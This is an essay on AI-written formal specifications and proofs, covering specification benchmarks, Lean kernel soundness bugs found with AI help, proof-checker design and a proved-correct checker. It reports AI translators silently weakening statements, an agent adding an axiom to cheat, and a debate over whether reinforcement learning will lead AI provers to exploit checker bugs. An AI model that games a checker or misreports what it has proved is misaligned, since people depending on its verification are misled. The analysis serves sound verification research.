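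Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that gives free delivery on orders over £100. An AI writes a program, a proof and this specification:

total(order) ≥ 100 → delivery(order) = 0

The program may be wrong even if the proof is valid. An order of exactly £100 gets free delivery, although the owner said "over". The owner may have meant the total after discounts, while the AI used the total before them. The formula also places no condition on smaller orders, so a program that never charged for delivery would satisfy it.

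A proof checker can't detect any of this, because it receives only a formal statement and a proof. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) explains that a sentence can't be compared automatically with its formal version because ordinary language has no formal definition. If the owner's wish were written as a second formula, a prover could show that the two formulas agree, but someone would still have to check that the second one matches what the owner wants.

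An AI translator can also change the meaning of a statement without warning. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. Its makers gave an AI translator the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator's Lean version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement was vacuously true and Lean could prove it. All the specially trained translators in that study made silent changes of this kind, and those that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

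### VeriBench: choosing the theorems

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents can decide what to prove about a program. Its 884 Python tasks are divided into a core set of 602 and an industry set of 282. The core set has 460 security examples, mostly pairs of a safe and a vulnerable program from an MIT course, and 142 other short programs, including classic algorithms and functions adapted from Python's standard library. The industry set covers 14 fields, such as aerospace, medical devices and cryptography.

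The agent receives a Python file with a short description, working code and tests. It has an hour to write a Lean version of the program, with its own tests, theorems and proofs. Nobody tells it which theorems to state. For comparison, each task has a reference file in Lean, which an AI model drafted and people corrected.

The score combines three measurements:

score = (T × P × A)^(1/3)

T is the share of files that type-check, meaning Lean accepts them as well formed even if some proofs are missing. P is the average share of the agent's own theorems that it proved. A is the estimated agreement between its theorems and the reference theorems. Because the formula multiplies the three, a high value for one can't make up for a value near zero for another.

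| System | Type-check (T) | Proved (P) | Agreement (A) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.29 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 4.6, a single call | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, on a different selection of tasks | 0.206 | 0.043 | 0.156 | 0.11 |
| Leanstral v2, a model specialized for Lean | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.10 |

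Codex and Claude Code got every file to type-check, while the other systems managed less than a third. Agreement was low for all of them. In the two rows for Sonnet 4.6, the share of files that type-checked rose from 31% to 100% with Lean's feedback, but agreement did not improve. Lean's error messages help a model write valid Lean, but they don't indicate whether it has chosen the right theorem.

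The agreement figures are rough. They are average ratings by a language model, Sonnet 4.6, which compared the statements on a scale from 0 to 10, and not the share of theorems that match. Miranda and colleagues checked a different AI judge against human ratings and found a moderate correlation of 0.61, or about 0.38 when they compared only rankings. A low rating doesn't mean that a theorem is bad, because an agent may have proved something true and useful that the reference file omits. The reference files contain proofs for only about 57% of their theorems.

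The scores come from 176 reference files in the core. For the industry set, the researchers measured only whether files type-check. Stronger models have since appeared, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date. Even a perfect score would not verify the Python program, because the theorems are about the agent's Lean version of it.

### A test with right and wrong answers

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested specifications on concrete inputs and outputs instead of asking a model for its opinion. They used 164 short programming problems. For each one, a model received a description and a correct program, and wrote a specification in Rocq. The specification then had to pass three steps:

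1. Rocq checks that it is well formed.
2. An AI prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, tries to prove that the specification accepts correct pairs of inputs and outputs, on average 756 per problem.
3. The researchers put small faults into the correct program, for instance by replacing a plus with a minus, and collect ten wrong outputs. If the prover can show that the specification accepts one of them, the specification is too weak.

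One programming problem is to sort every third element of a list, starting with the first, and leave the others alone. The list [5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2] should become [2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5]. If a specification doesn't require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, it would also accept [0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0]. The third step reveals this omission only if one of the faulty programs changes the numbers themselves, not just their order. A program that sorted in the wrong direction would not reveal it, because even the weak specification rejects that output.

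Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote specifications that passed all three steps for 28.05% of the problems, GPT-5 for 15.24%, Claude 4.5 Opus for 14.63% and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 1.22%. These scores are a less reliable measure of the specifications than they seem, because the prover was weak. When Yang and colleagues gave it specifications written by human experts, only 30.49% passed the second step. Gemini's specifications did nearly as well as the experts', and many of the failures may have been good specifications that the prover could not handle.

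Some failures were clearly due to the models, since about 22% of Gemini's specifications and 92% of DeepSeek's were not valid Rocq. None of the specifications that passed the second step failed the third, which suggests that the models seldom wrote overly weak specifications for such simple problems. But the test used ten wrong outputs per problem and a weak prover, so it could have missed some.

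The models may have looked better here than on VeriBench partly because the task was narrower. They had to describe everything about the output of a small function, while VeriBench's agents had to choose which properties mattered. On 52.3% of *VERINA*'s tasks, the best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, wrote specifications that were neither too weak nor too strong. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which 89.5% of an agent's graduate-level mathematical statements compiled in Lean but only 60.5% were faithful.

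### Bugs found by writing specifications

An imperfect specification can still expose real bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Claude used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several things happen at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on timing).

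Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the code is correct. When Claude reads a program and describes it in Lean, the description is Claude's interpretation. It might leave out what happens after an error, and every proof about it would still be valid. This matters less for finding bugs, because a programmer can check each reported bug against the real code, but a report that no bugs remain can't be checked that way.

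Their company sells expert verification, but independent evidence supports their view. The SysMoBench benchmark researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, implements Raft, a method that lets several servers agree on the order of events. Claude essentially reproduced the general description from the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the code.

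Monad, a blockchain, shows how writing a specification can expose a fault before the code exists. To save time, Monad accepts transactions before executing earlier ones, so it relies on account balances that are about three blocks old. If a sender has spent the money in the meantime, the account can't cover the transaction fee, and the chain stops. The design therefore reserves 10 units of Monad's currency in each account for fees. Category Labs, which develops the software, set out to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it is executed.

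In the original design document for the Monad blockchain, the system checked only the sender's balance after each transaction. But a transaction from Bob could trigger code that emptied Alice's account after Monad had already accepted a transaction from Alice. Engineers found the mistake in 2025 while modelling the design in Rocq, and their handwritten proof took four person-weeks. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same document and missed this bug but found another.

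A later bug was in the C++ code, which differed from the model the engineers had proved correct. It crashed one computer on the test network and appeared only with certain timing. Claude Opus 4.8 did not find the bug when given the code and the design document. When given the function's formal specification, Claude first produced a false proof sketch, then found the bug when the engineers asked for a counterexample. Category Labs reports that agents often spend days trying to prove a false statement that they can refute almost immediately when asked to.

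Few of these trials have been run, and newer models working without a specification found some bugs that older models had found only while attempting a proof. The evidence that specifications help with review is therefore promising but not conclusive.

Category Labs later proved that the C++ function matches the model. The proof assumes seven properties of how transactions run, and the Rust code that accepts transactions is unverified. The theorem also holds if the system cancels transactions unnecessarily, since a cancelled transaction can still pay its fee, and an internal review found that the system was doing this.

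*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) goes furthest in removing people from the process. It describes AI agents that study a project, write specifications and prove theorems in Lean with almost no human labour. On three existing projects, the agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are better evidence of the system's value than the number of theorems, because the agents chose which theorems to prove and could have chosen easy ones.

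### The argument that faithful translation is impossible

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully into a formal language. They imagine a textbook with an endless list of polynomial equations. For one of them, the textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

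has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

This trivial-looking remark makes sense only if there is some n for which no choice of x₁ to xₖ solves the equation. Otherwise r is undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. To decide, the translator has to know whether such an n exists.

No program can always answer that question. Even for a single n, no program can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in natural numbers. This is as hard as the halting problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. Deciding whether *some* n has no solution is harder still, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem would sometimes fail. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to problems at every higher level of difficulty, and conclude that faithful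 translation is harder than any computational problem.

Lean doesn't prevent the mistake. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, for example, has the solution x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 for every n, so the textbook's smallest n does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the theorem.

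Bastounis and colleagues also give examples from practice. In 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, using other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious errors, and one who examined a book said that none of its statements was accurate. The proof in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also differs from its Lean version. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean establishes the final theorem, but the Lean proof does not confirm the argument in the paper.

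That last complaint matters little for software. People who use a program need the theorem about it to be true and relevant, whether or not the proof follows an argument someone wrote in English.

The impossibility result also matters less for software than it might seem. It applies to a translator that must handle every possible text correctly without help, whereas a developer needs only one specification and can answer questions about it. If the AI asks whether an order of exactly £100 qualifies for free delivery, the shop owner can decide the answer rather than compute it. A translator could also refuse to use "the smallest n" until someone has proved that it exists. It would then refuse some legitimate texts, but this would rarely be a problem in ordinary software, where the smallest item usually comes from a finite list and exists unless the list is empty.

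Hidden default values can give a specification requirements that nobody intended. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does 3 − 5 when both are natural numbers. A specification that defines an average as the total divided by the count therefore requires an average of 0 for an empty list. Reviewers have to know these conventions as well as read the theorem.

Kleppmann expects AI to help translate between formal and ordinary language, and calls the loss of subtleties a "manageable risk". That seems right for a short specification whose reviewer knows what the program is for, but less convincing for one that runs to thousands of lines.

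### Ways to check a specification

The easiest check is to test the formula against concrete examples. If the shop owner says that an order of exactly £100 should have a £5 delivery charge, the formula fails. A £40 order with a £5 charge reveals nothing, because the formula allows any charge on small orders. A deliberately broken program exposes that gap. If the program never charges for delivery but still satisfies the formula, the formula is missing a rule for small orders.

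Automated versions of these checks find real mistakes. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Proofs and Intuitions, 2026) reports that tests on generated inputs showed that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks were too weak. Such tests also take much less work than proofs.

Someone else can also write a second specification and try to prove that the two are equivalent. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests AI-written specifications by requiring a proof that each is equivalent to a hidden one. If a second writer had required free delivery only for totals above £100, the proof would fail at exactly £100, and people would know what to ask the owner. However, two writers can share a misunderstanding, and two copies of the same model are especially likely to. Equivalence is also hard to prove. Yang and colleagues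 proved it for only 31% of the specifications that had passed their tests.

Asking an AI to judge the specification is easier but less reliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for Verus in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

A person can also read a plain-language translation of the formal statement. *Symbolic Informalization* proposes producing this translation with fixed rules instead of a language model. The owner would then see "orders of 100 or more" and could object. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a translation back into English needs checking too. Fixed rules reduce this problem because experts can check them once, but the owner still has to notice that the statement differs from what they meant.

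None of these methods ensures that a Lean model matches the real program. To address this, *AutoSpec* (2026) uses Aeneas to translate Rust code into Lean mechanically, so the match doesn't depend on an AI's interpretation. When no such translator exists, Tolmach and Klaus suggest comparing the model and the program on generated inputs, much as Anthropic's researchers compared their Python interpreter with CPython.

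A person has to review the main theorem. The *Vero* benchmark uses a formal audit that can show whether any program could satisfy a specification, but not whether the specification is the right one, so people review every specification. This review can be a small part of a project. chihchengliang (2026) cites an estimate from the paper *Lean Atlas* that 95% to 99% of proofs need no human review, provided that the reader trusts Lean and its mathematical library.

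In the xv6 project, the part that people have to read is only about 0.3% of the Rocq development, but it is still thousands of lines long. The researchers nearly missed that an earlier theorem about crashes guaranteed nothing. A short theorem is much easier to review, but only some programs have requirements that fit into one.

### Proofs of safety for AI systems

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that AI systems should carry proofs of safety, because checking a proof is easier than finding one. People may never understand how a very capable AI works, but a small program can check its proofs, and even a very capable AI can't prove a false theorem in a sound system. People could therefore use software from an AI they don't trust, and hardware could be designed to run only programs that come with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that AI can turn what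 neural networks have learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that a proof about behaviour in the physical world would need a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification within the model. The result could be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee. The world model can also be uncertain, as long as it allows for a wide enough range of outcomes. Engineers similarly design bridges to carry more than the heaviest load they expect.

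This idea has public funding in Britain. Ammann (2026), in a document for the research agency ARIA, sets out a programme to use AI to increase the speed, scale and scope of mathematical modelling and formal verification. Ammann argues that verification has fallen behind AI agents, which can produce more in an hour than a team of people once did in months.

Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, but people need safety in the physical world. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a far more accurate model of its effects on the human body than biology can offer. If the model's margin of uncertainty is wide enough to cover everything biologists can't exclude, it may be impossible to prove that a sequence is safe. Even a perfect model would need precise measurements of the starting conditions.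 A proof about a machine also holds only while the machine matches its description, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

Since that exchange, proofs have become much easier to produce, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped. This does little to answer Dickson, who sees modelling and measurement as the main obstacles. The xv6 researchers found that even processors, which are built to follow a written standard, are hard to model exactly, and no such standard exists for the human body or society.

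The proposal is much stronger for limits inside a computer. "This AI cannot change files outside its own folder" is a statement about a kernel and a processor, and the xv6 project has already proved a similar limit for programs in its sandbox. Whether "This AI will never help anyone make a dangerous virus" is true depends on biology and on what people do with the AI's answers. A proof could show that an AI cannot break out of its sandbox, but not that it cannot persuade someone to let it out.

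## False proofs that the Lean checker accepted in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean's official kernel, the unverified C++ program that checks its proofs, accept false statements. Even a perfect specification is useless if the checker accepts an invalid proof. In December 2025, Kleppmann had considered that risk negligible. He described proof checkers as small programs that are themselves verified, which made it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker". That description fits a few checkers, such as Candle, a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light, but not Lean's kernel.

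Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof and from which every other statement follows. A single fault that lets the checker accept a proof of False is therefore enough to "prove" anything, including that a program with a known crash never crashes.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

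On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted it. But it worked only because of a bug in the kernel, as de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix one hour later.

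The bug was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which are defined by the ways to build their values. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. Some inductive types are nested, meaning that the definition puts the new type inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a number and a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it generates.

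In "list of trees", "trees" is a parameter that fixes what the list contains. Some types also have a parameter that their contents never use. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type for one of these types, it dropped the unused parameter before checking it. Someone could therefore hide an expression that breaks Lean's typing rules in that parameter and use it to get a proof of False accepted.

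Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger the bug because Lean's front end, which translates source code for the kernel, checks the label and rejects the bad expression. The false proof instead used metaprogramming, which lets a Lean program build definitions and send them straight to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the label, but the week-old version that accepted the proof had an unrelated bug in its handling of projections. These are expressions that take one part out of a structured value, such as the first number of a pair. A projection names the type of the value, and nanoda did not verify that name, so it accepted the expression hidden in the label. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

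According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

The Collatz proof passed two checkers by combining two different bugs. This weakens the usual argument for a second checker, which is that two separately written programs are unlikely to share a bug. A third checker, lean4lean, did share a bug with the official kernel, because its code for inductive types was translated from the official code. Extra checkers still make an attack harder, but they protect better against accidental errors than against someone searching for a proof that passes all of them.

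### A bug in the program or in the logic?

De Moura calls the fault "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". Lean's logic requires every expression to obey the typing rules, and the kernel failed to enforce this in one place. An inconsistent logic would be more serious, because even a correct checker would accept false proofs until someone changed the rules. With an implementation bug, developers can repair the kernel and users can recheck their existing proofs. The proofs about programs described earlier would fail this recheck only if they depended on the bug, which is unlikely for proofs that nobody designed to exploit it.

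The front end rejected the bad expression, which supports de Moura's view. But by August nobody had finished a machine-checked proof that this part of the logic is consistent. The lean4lean project was working on one, but it did not yet cover inductive types. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a Lean programmer named Thomas wishes Lean had a written mathematical definition of its type theory. At present the theory is in effect defined by whatever the kernel accepts, so it can be hard to tell whether a fault is in the logic or the program. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people exaggerated the worries about nested types. Breitner always found the theory plausible and thought the complicated bookkeeping was the more likely source of bugs.

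### The bug hunt in July and August

Before the Collatz bug that summer, Patrick Hulin found another with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a release on 22 July fixed it, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). An attacker could exploit Hulin's bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already make Lean accept a bad proof in cruder ways, so the bug added little danger.

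After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialized in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. Lean's developers had fixed them all by 1 August. These bugs, too, were reachable only through metaprogramming, and nanoda caught all of them. The developers also added internal checks to the kernel. The public website for comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, began running nanoda by default.

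A second postmortem followed on 24 August. The next major release, on 14 September, fixed three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

Nanoda also failed to catch one of the faults listed in Lean's release notes. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If other code could read a number out of a proof, one proof of a statement might contain 0 and another 1, and 0 would then equal 1. The kernel therefore has a guard against reading data out of proofs, but it must identify an expression as a proof to apply the guard. When it could not simplify an expression far enough to tell, it treated the expression as not being a proof. The corrected kernel rejects such expressions. According to the Lean Language Reference, the developers believe that lean4lean never had this bug.

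Another fault came from a shortcut in how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal. The kernel makes this check often, so it saved time by storing successful comparisons in groups. If A matched B and B matched C, the kernel put all three in one group and treated A and C as equal without comparing them. But A and C can fail Lean's equality test even when the other two pairs pass, so the shortcut could give a wrong answer.

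According to the release notes, some of the bugs can be exploited only by malicious code running in the same process, while others still work after Lean exports a proof as plain data. Bugs of the second kind could make comparator accept a false proof too, unless the user also runs an outside checker such as nanoda, as the Lean Language Reference explains.

Breitner describes a short spike in the number of bugs found, after many years in which people had found very few. Other proof assistants had a spike too. The kernels had probably contained many of these bugs for a long time, and AI models made it much easier to look for them.

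### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September, the security company Trail of Bits showed a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a few lines long, that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a bug in Lean's runtime, the code that supports compiled Lean programs. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, stresses that the kernel's logic was not at fault. The company had found the bug by accident while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6.

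Some theorems can be proved by a long calculation, such as checking that a large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation step by step using the rules of the logic, but this is slow. A tactic called `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom, so the kernel does not check it. The proof is only as reliable as the compiler, the runtime and any hand-optimized code that replaces a Lean function when the program runs.

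The mistake was in one of those replacements, a function that extracts part of a string. Suppose a program asks for one byte of the string "a truly marvelous proof" at a position astronomically far past the end. The function's definition in Lean gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty, and by `native_decide` that it was not. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

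The fault also broke memory safety. The developers fixed that problem about three hours after the report, but needed five days to make the two versions of the function agree.

This is the second serious runtime fault in these cases. The first, which the blogger found while fuzzing lean-zip, could corrupt a running program but did not invalidate the theorem about it. When a proof uses `native_decide`, however, a runtime fault can lead Lean to accept a false theorem.

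Anyone who listed the false proof's axioms could easily spot the problem, because `native_decide` appeared as an extra one. An outside checker can't confirm a proof that uses `native_decide`, since it has no access to Lean's compiler. According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, compiled calculations are acceptable inside well-tested tactics such as `bv_decide`, which handles fixed-size binary numbers. Proofs about programs often need facts about such numbers, so compiled code is more useful for them than for proofs in pure mathematics. But a user who wants several checkers to confirm a program's proof has to avoid compiled calculations.

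Different defences work against each of these faults, all of which now have fixes:

| Fault | What accepted the false proof | What rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Hulin's kernel bug | The official kernel, with malicious code in the same process | Comparator |
| Collatz bug | The official kernel and an older nanoda | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Bugs from OpenAI's search | The official kernel | Nanoda |
| Data read out of a proof | The official kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
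| String-cutting fault | The official kernel, which relied on the compiled result | A look at the list of axioms |

### Paulson's case against large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design left it open to this kind of bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published two days after the Collatz bug report, Paulson (2026) acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. But Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, so a mistake in handling them can make every theorem doubtful. Isabelle constructs inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles. A mistake in that construction cannot produce a false theorem, because the construction lies outside the kernel. Paulson says building the types this way is "like breaking rocks", but considers it worthwhile.

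Paulson also objects to the burden of storing proofs. In Isabelle, a theorem is a value of a protected type that only the kernel's rules of inference can create, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof. Lean instead stores the whole proof as a proof term. Lean's supporters say this lets other programs check the proof independently, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed.

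Within days, nanoda had caught all the bugs from OpenAI's search, although these came from a deliberate hunt, not from mistakes in a real proof. It then missed a later bug. Independent checkers therefore have a better record than Paulson suggested in July, but it is not good enough to rely on a single checker.

A stronger reply comes from de Moura's response to a different proposal, to restrict metaprogramming so that nobody could send bad definitions to the kernel. De Moura calls this misguided. Someone determined to submit a false proof could also write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. Stored proof terms make this separation possible. Isabelle's protected type depends on the programming language to keep the prover's code away from the kernel, which is reasonable when colleagues write the code.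 For proofs from an untrusted AI, it is safer to send a stored proof to another computer that never runs the AI's code.

Lean's developers have moved towards Paulson's position on the size of the kernel. They are simplifying the kernel's rules, and one of them is working on simpler kernels. Breitner has built a tool that constructs any of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the results behave as they should, which is honest toil in Paulson's sense. Stored proofs are also a burden. De Moura admits that the current method of exporting proofs to outside checkers does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

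### Whether AI provers exploit such faults unprompted

In all these cases, the people involved were either looking for bugs or knew they had one. It would be more worrying if an AI told to prove a theorem quietly used a fault in the checker instead. On 3 December 2026, Breitner called this concern theoretical. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without an explicit request, "only publicity stunts" in which someone made the agent look sneaky.

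Agents have cheated in simpler ways; one added an axiom during the xv6 project. Listing the axioms reveals that trick but would not reveal a kernel bug like the Collatz one.

Reinforcement learning could make this problem worse, because it rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof. Suppose legitimate attempts at a hard theorem succeed once in a thousand tries, while a trick that exploits a kernel bug works every time, on any statement, true or false. If the model finds the trick, training will strongly favour it. One simple precaution is to include statements known to be false in the training set, because any accepted proof of one reveals a fault.

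*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* is a bet about this danger between Thomas and Max, a formal-methods researcher. Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. Max also notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs deliberately or noticed some because a model had exploited them in training. De Moura's postmortem describes a deliberate search, but outsiders can't see a company's training runs, and Breitner's observation does not cover them.

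The two have bet $256. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated proof of an apparently important result that passes comparator, and experienced Lean programmers who examine it need at least 48 hours to see that it is flawed. The proof could exploit a bug or merely misstate the theorem.

Thomas also expects some AI to cheat, but thinks people will probably notice quickly. A suspicious proof can be exported as data and examined in many ways without running any of the AI's code, and other checks usually catch a trick that fools the kernel. For example, when Thomas's method writes the Collatz proof's definitions back out as source code, Lean rejects the bad definition before it reaches the kernel. Thomas worries more about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof. That worry applies to software, since Claude's no-crash proofs ran to about 180 million lines, though they were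 in Rocq, not Lean.

Max could win the bet even if a person asked a model for a convincing false proof. The result will therefore reveal more about how well people detect false proofs than about whether AI produces them unprompted.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician with a grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, suggests that readers ask four questions to judge an AI-written Lean proof. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026), published on Buzzard's blog in November, rejects both the view that a Lean proof must be right and the view that soundness bugs have made such proofs worthless.

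A Lean statement may not match the claim it is meant to express. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zero (0³ + 0³ = 0³). That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove the statement with a sound checker, but a mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove can go unnoticed. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

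Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved using AI, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem, since an error would probably have made it false. Such evidence is weaker for software, where an error often makes the specification weaker and the proof easier.

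When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory compiling it, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard compiles AI-generated code in a sandbox because it could in theory delete his files.

The other two questions in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel accepts it. The website applied all four questions to 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file. The newest version of Lean could not compile two of them and listed an extra standard axiom for eight theorems, though the theorems' meaning had not changed. Thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. Most of the real problems in this small test were in the descriptions.

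Software can answer much of this, but not all:

| Question | Tools | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Comparator and SafeVerify confirm that the proof is of the statement in a trusted file | Read that statement and its definitions |
| Does it compile? | Lean, inside a sandbox | Find a large enough computer |
| Which axioms does it use? | Lean's axiom list, comparator, SafeVerify | Judge any that are not standard |
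| Does a second kernel agree? | `lake check --paranoid`, or comparator with nanoda | Keep the checkers up to date |

Lean 4.35 adds the command `lake check --paranoid`, which exports a project and checks it with the official kernel and four others. Two of those four, con-leche and con-ron, have correctness proofs. According to de Moura, the command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, instead of possibly giving a wrong answer. Developers can test new checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, which runs them on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

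Comparator offers the strongest protection against a malicious proof, but Lean's guide lists several things the user has to trust, including the sandbox where comparator builds the proof, comparator's own code and the statement in the trusted file.

*SafeVerify* is a simpler tool used by several websites for verified code and by the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a benchmark of contest mathematics. It compares two compiled Lean files, one with the required statements and one with the submitted answers. It rechecks the contents of both with the kernel, then confirms that the names, statements and finished definitions match and that the answers use only Lean's three standard axioms. It also rejects functions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, since these could let an endless loop pass as a solution to a programming task.

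By default, SafeVerify does not recheck the libraries that a file imports. It also doesn't detect two Lean attributes, `implemented_by` and `extern`, which replace a function with different code when the program runs. A submission could therefore include a valid proof about one function and run another. SafeVerify's documentation recommends searching the source code for these attributes separately.

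## Proof checkers that are themselves proved correct

Running several checkers makes it harder to get a false proof accepted, but any of them may have bugs. In Joachim Breitner's view, the real fix was always a checker proved never to accept a false statement. Lean has shipped with one, called con-leche, since October 2026. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. Con-leche is therefore both a remedy for the summer's bugs and another example of machine-written code with a machine-written proof. Breitner began a first attempt on 30 July, so the work took at most eleven weeks.

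### What the theorem guarantees

Con-leche reads an environment, which is a list of definitions and theorems with their proofs, and decides whether to accept it. In simplified form, Claude proved that if a certain set theory S is consistent, then for every environment E,

con-leche accepts E → E has a model in S

A model interprets each expression in E as a set, so that every theorem in E is true. The statement False is not true in any model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it.

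This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, such as the dropped parameter behind the Collatz "disproof". But the theorem does not require con-leche to accept any proofs, so a checker that rejected every proof would also satisfy it, just as a zkVM circuit that rejects every row satisfies a soundness theorem. The evidence that con-leche is useful comes from running it. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and that it executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel.

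### Lean expressions as sets

Breitner explains the basic idea of the proof in connection with the first attempt, which con-leche replaced. Every Lean expression e gets a meaning as a set, written [e]. For example:

| Lean expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The type of natural numbers | The set {0, 1, 2, …} |
| 2 + 2 | The same member of that set as 4 |
| The function that doubles a number | The pairs (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 4), … |
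| The statement 2 + 2 = 4 | A set with one member |
| The statement False | The empty set |

A checker mostly does two things. It simplifies expressions, and it works out their types. Each has to respect the meanings:

- If the checker simplifies e to e′, then [e] = [e′].
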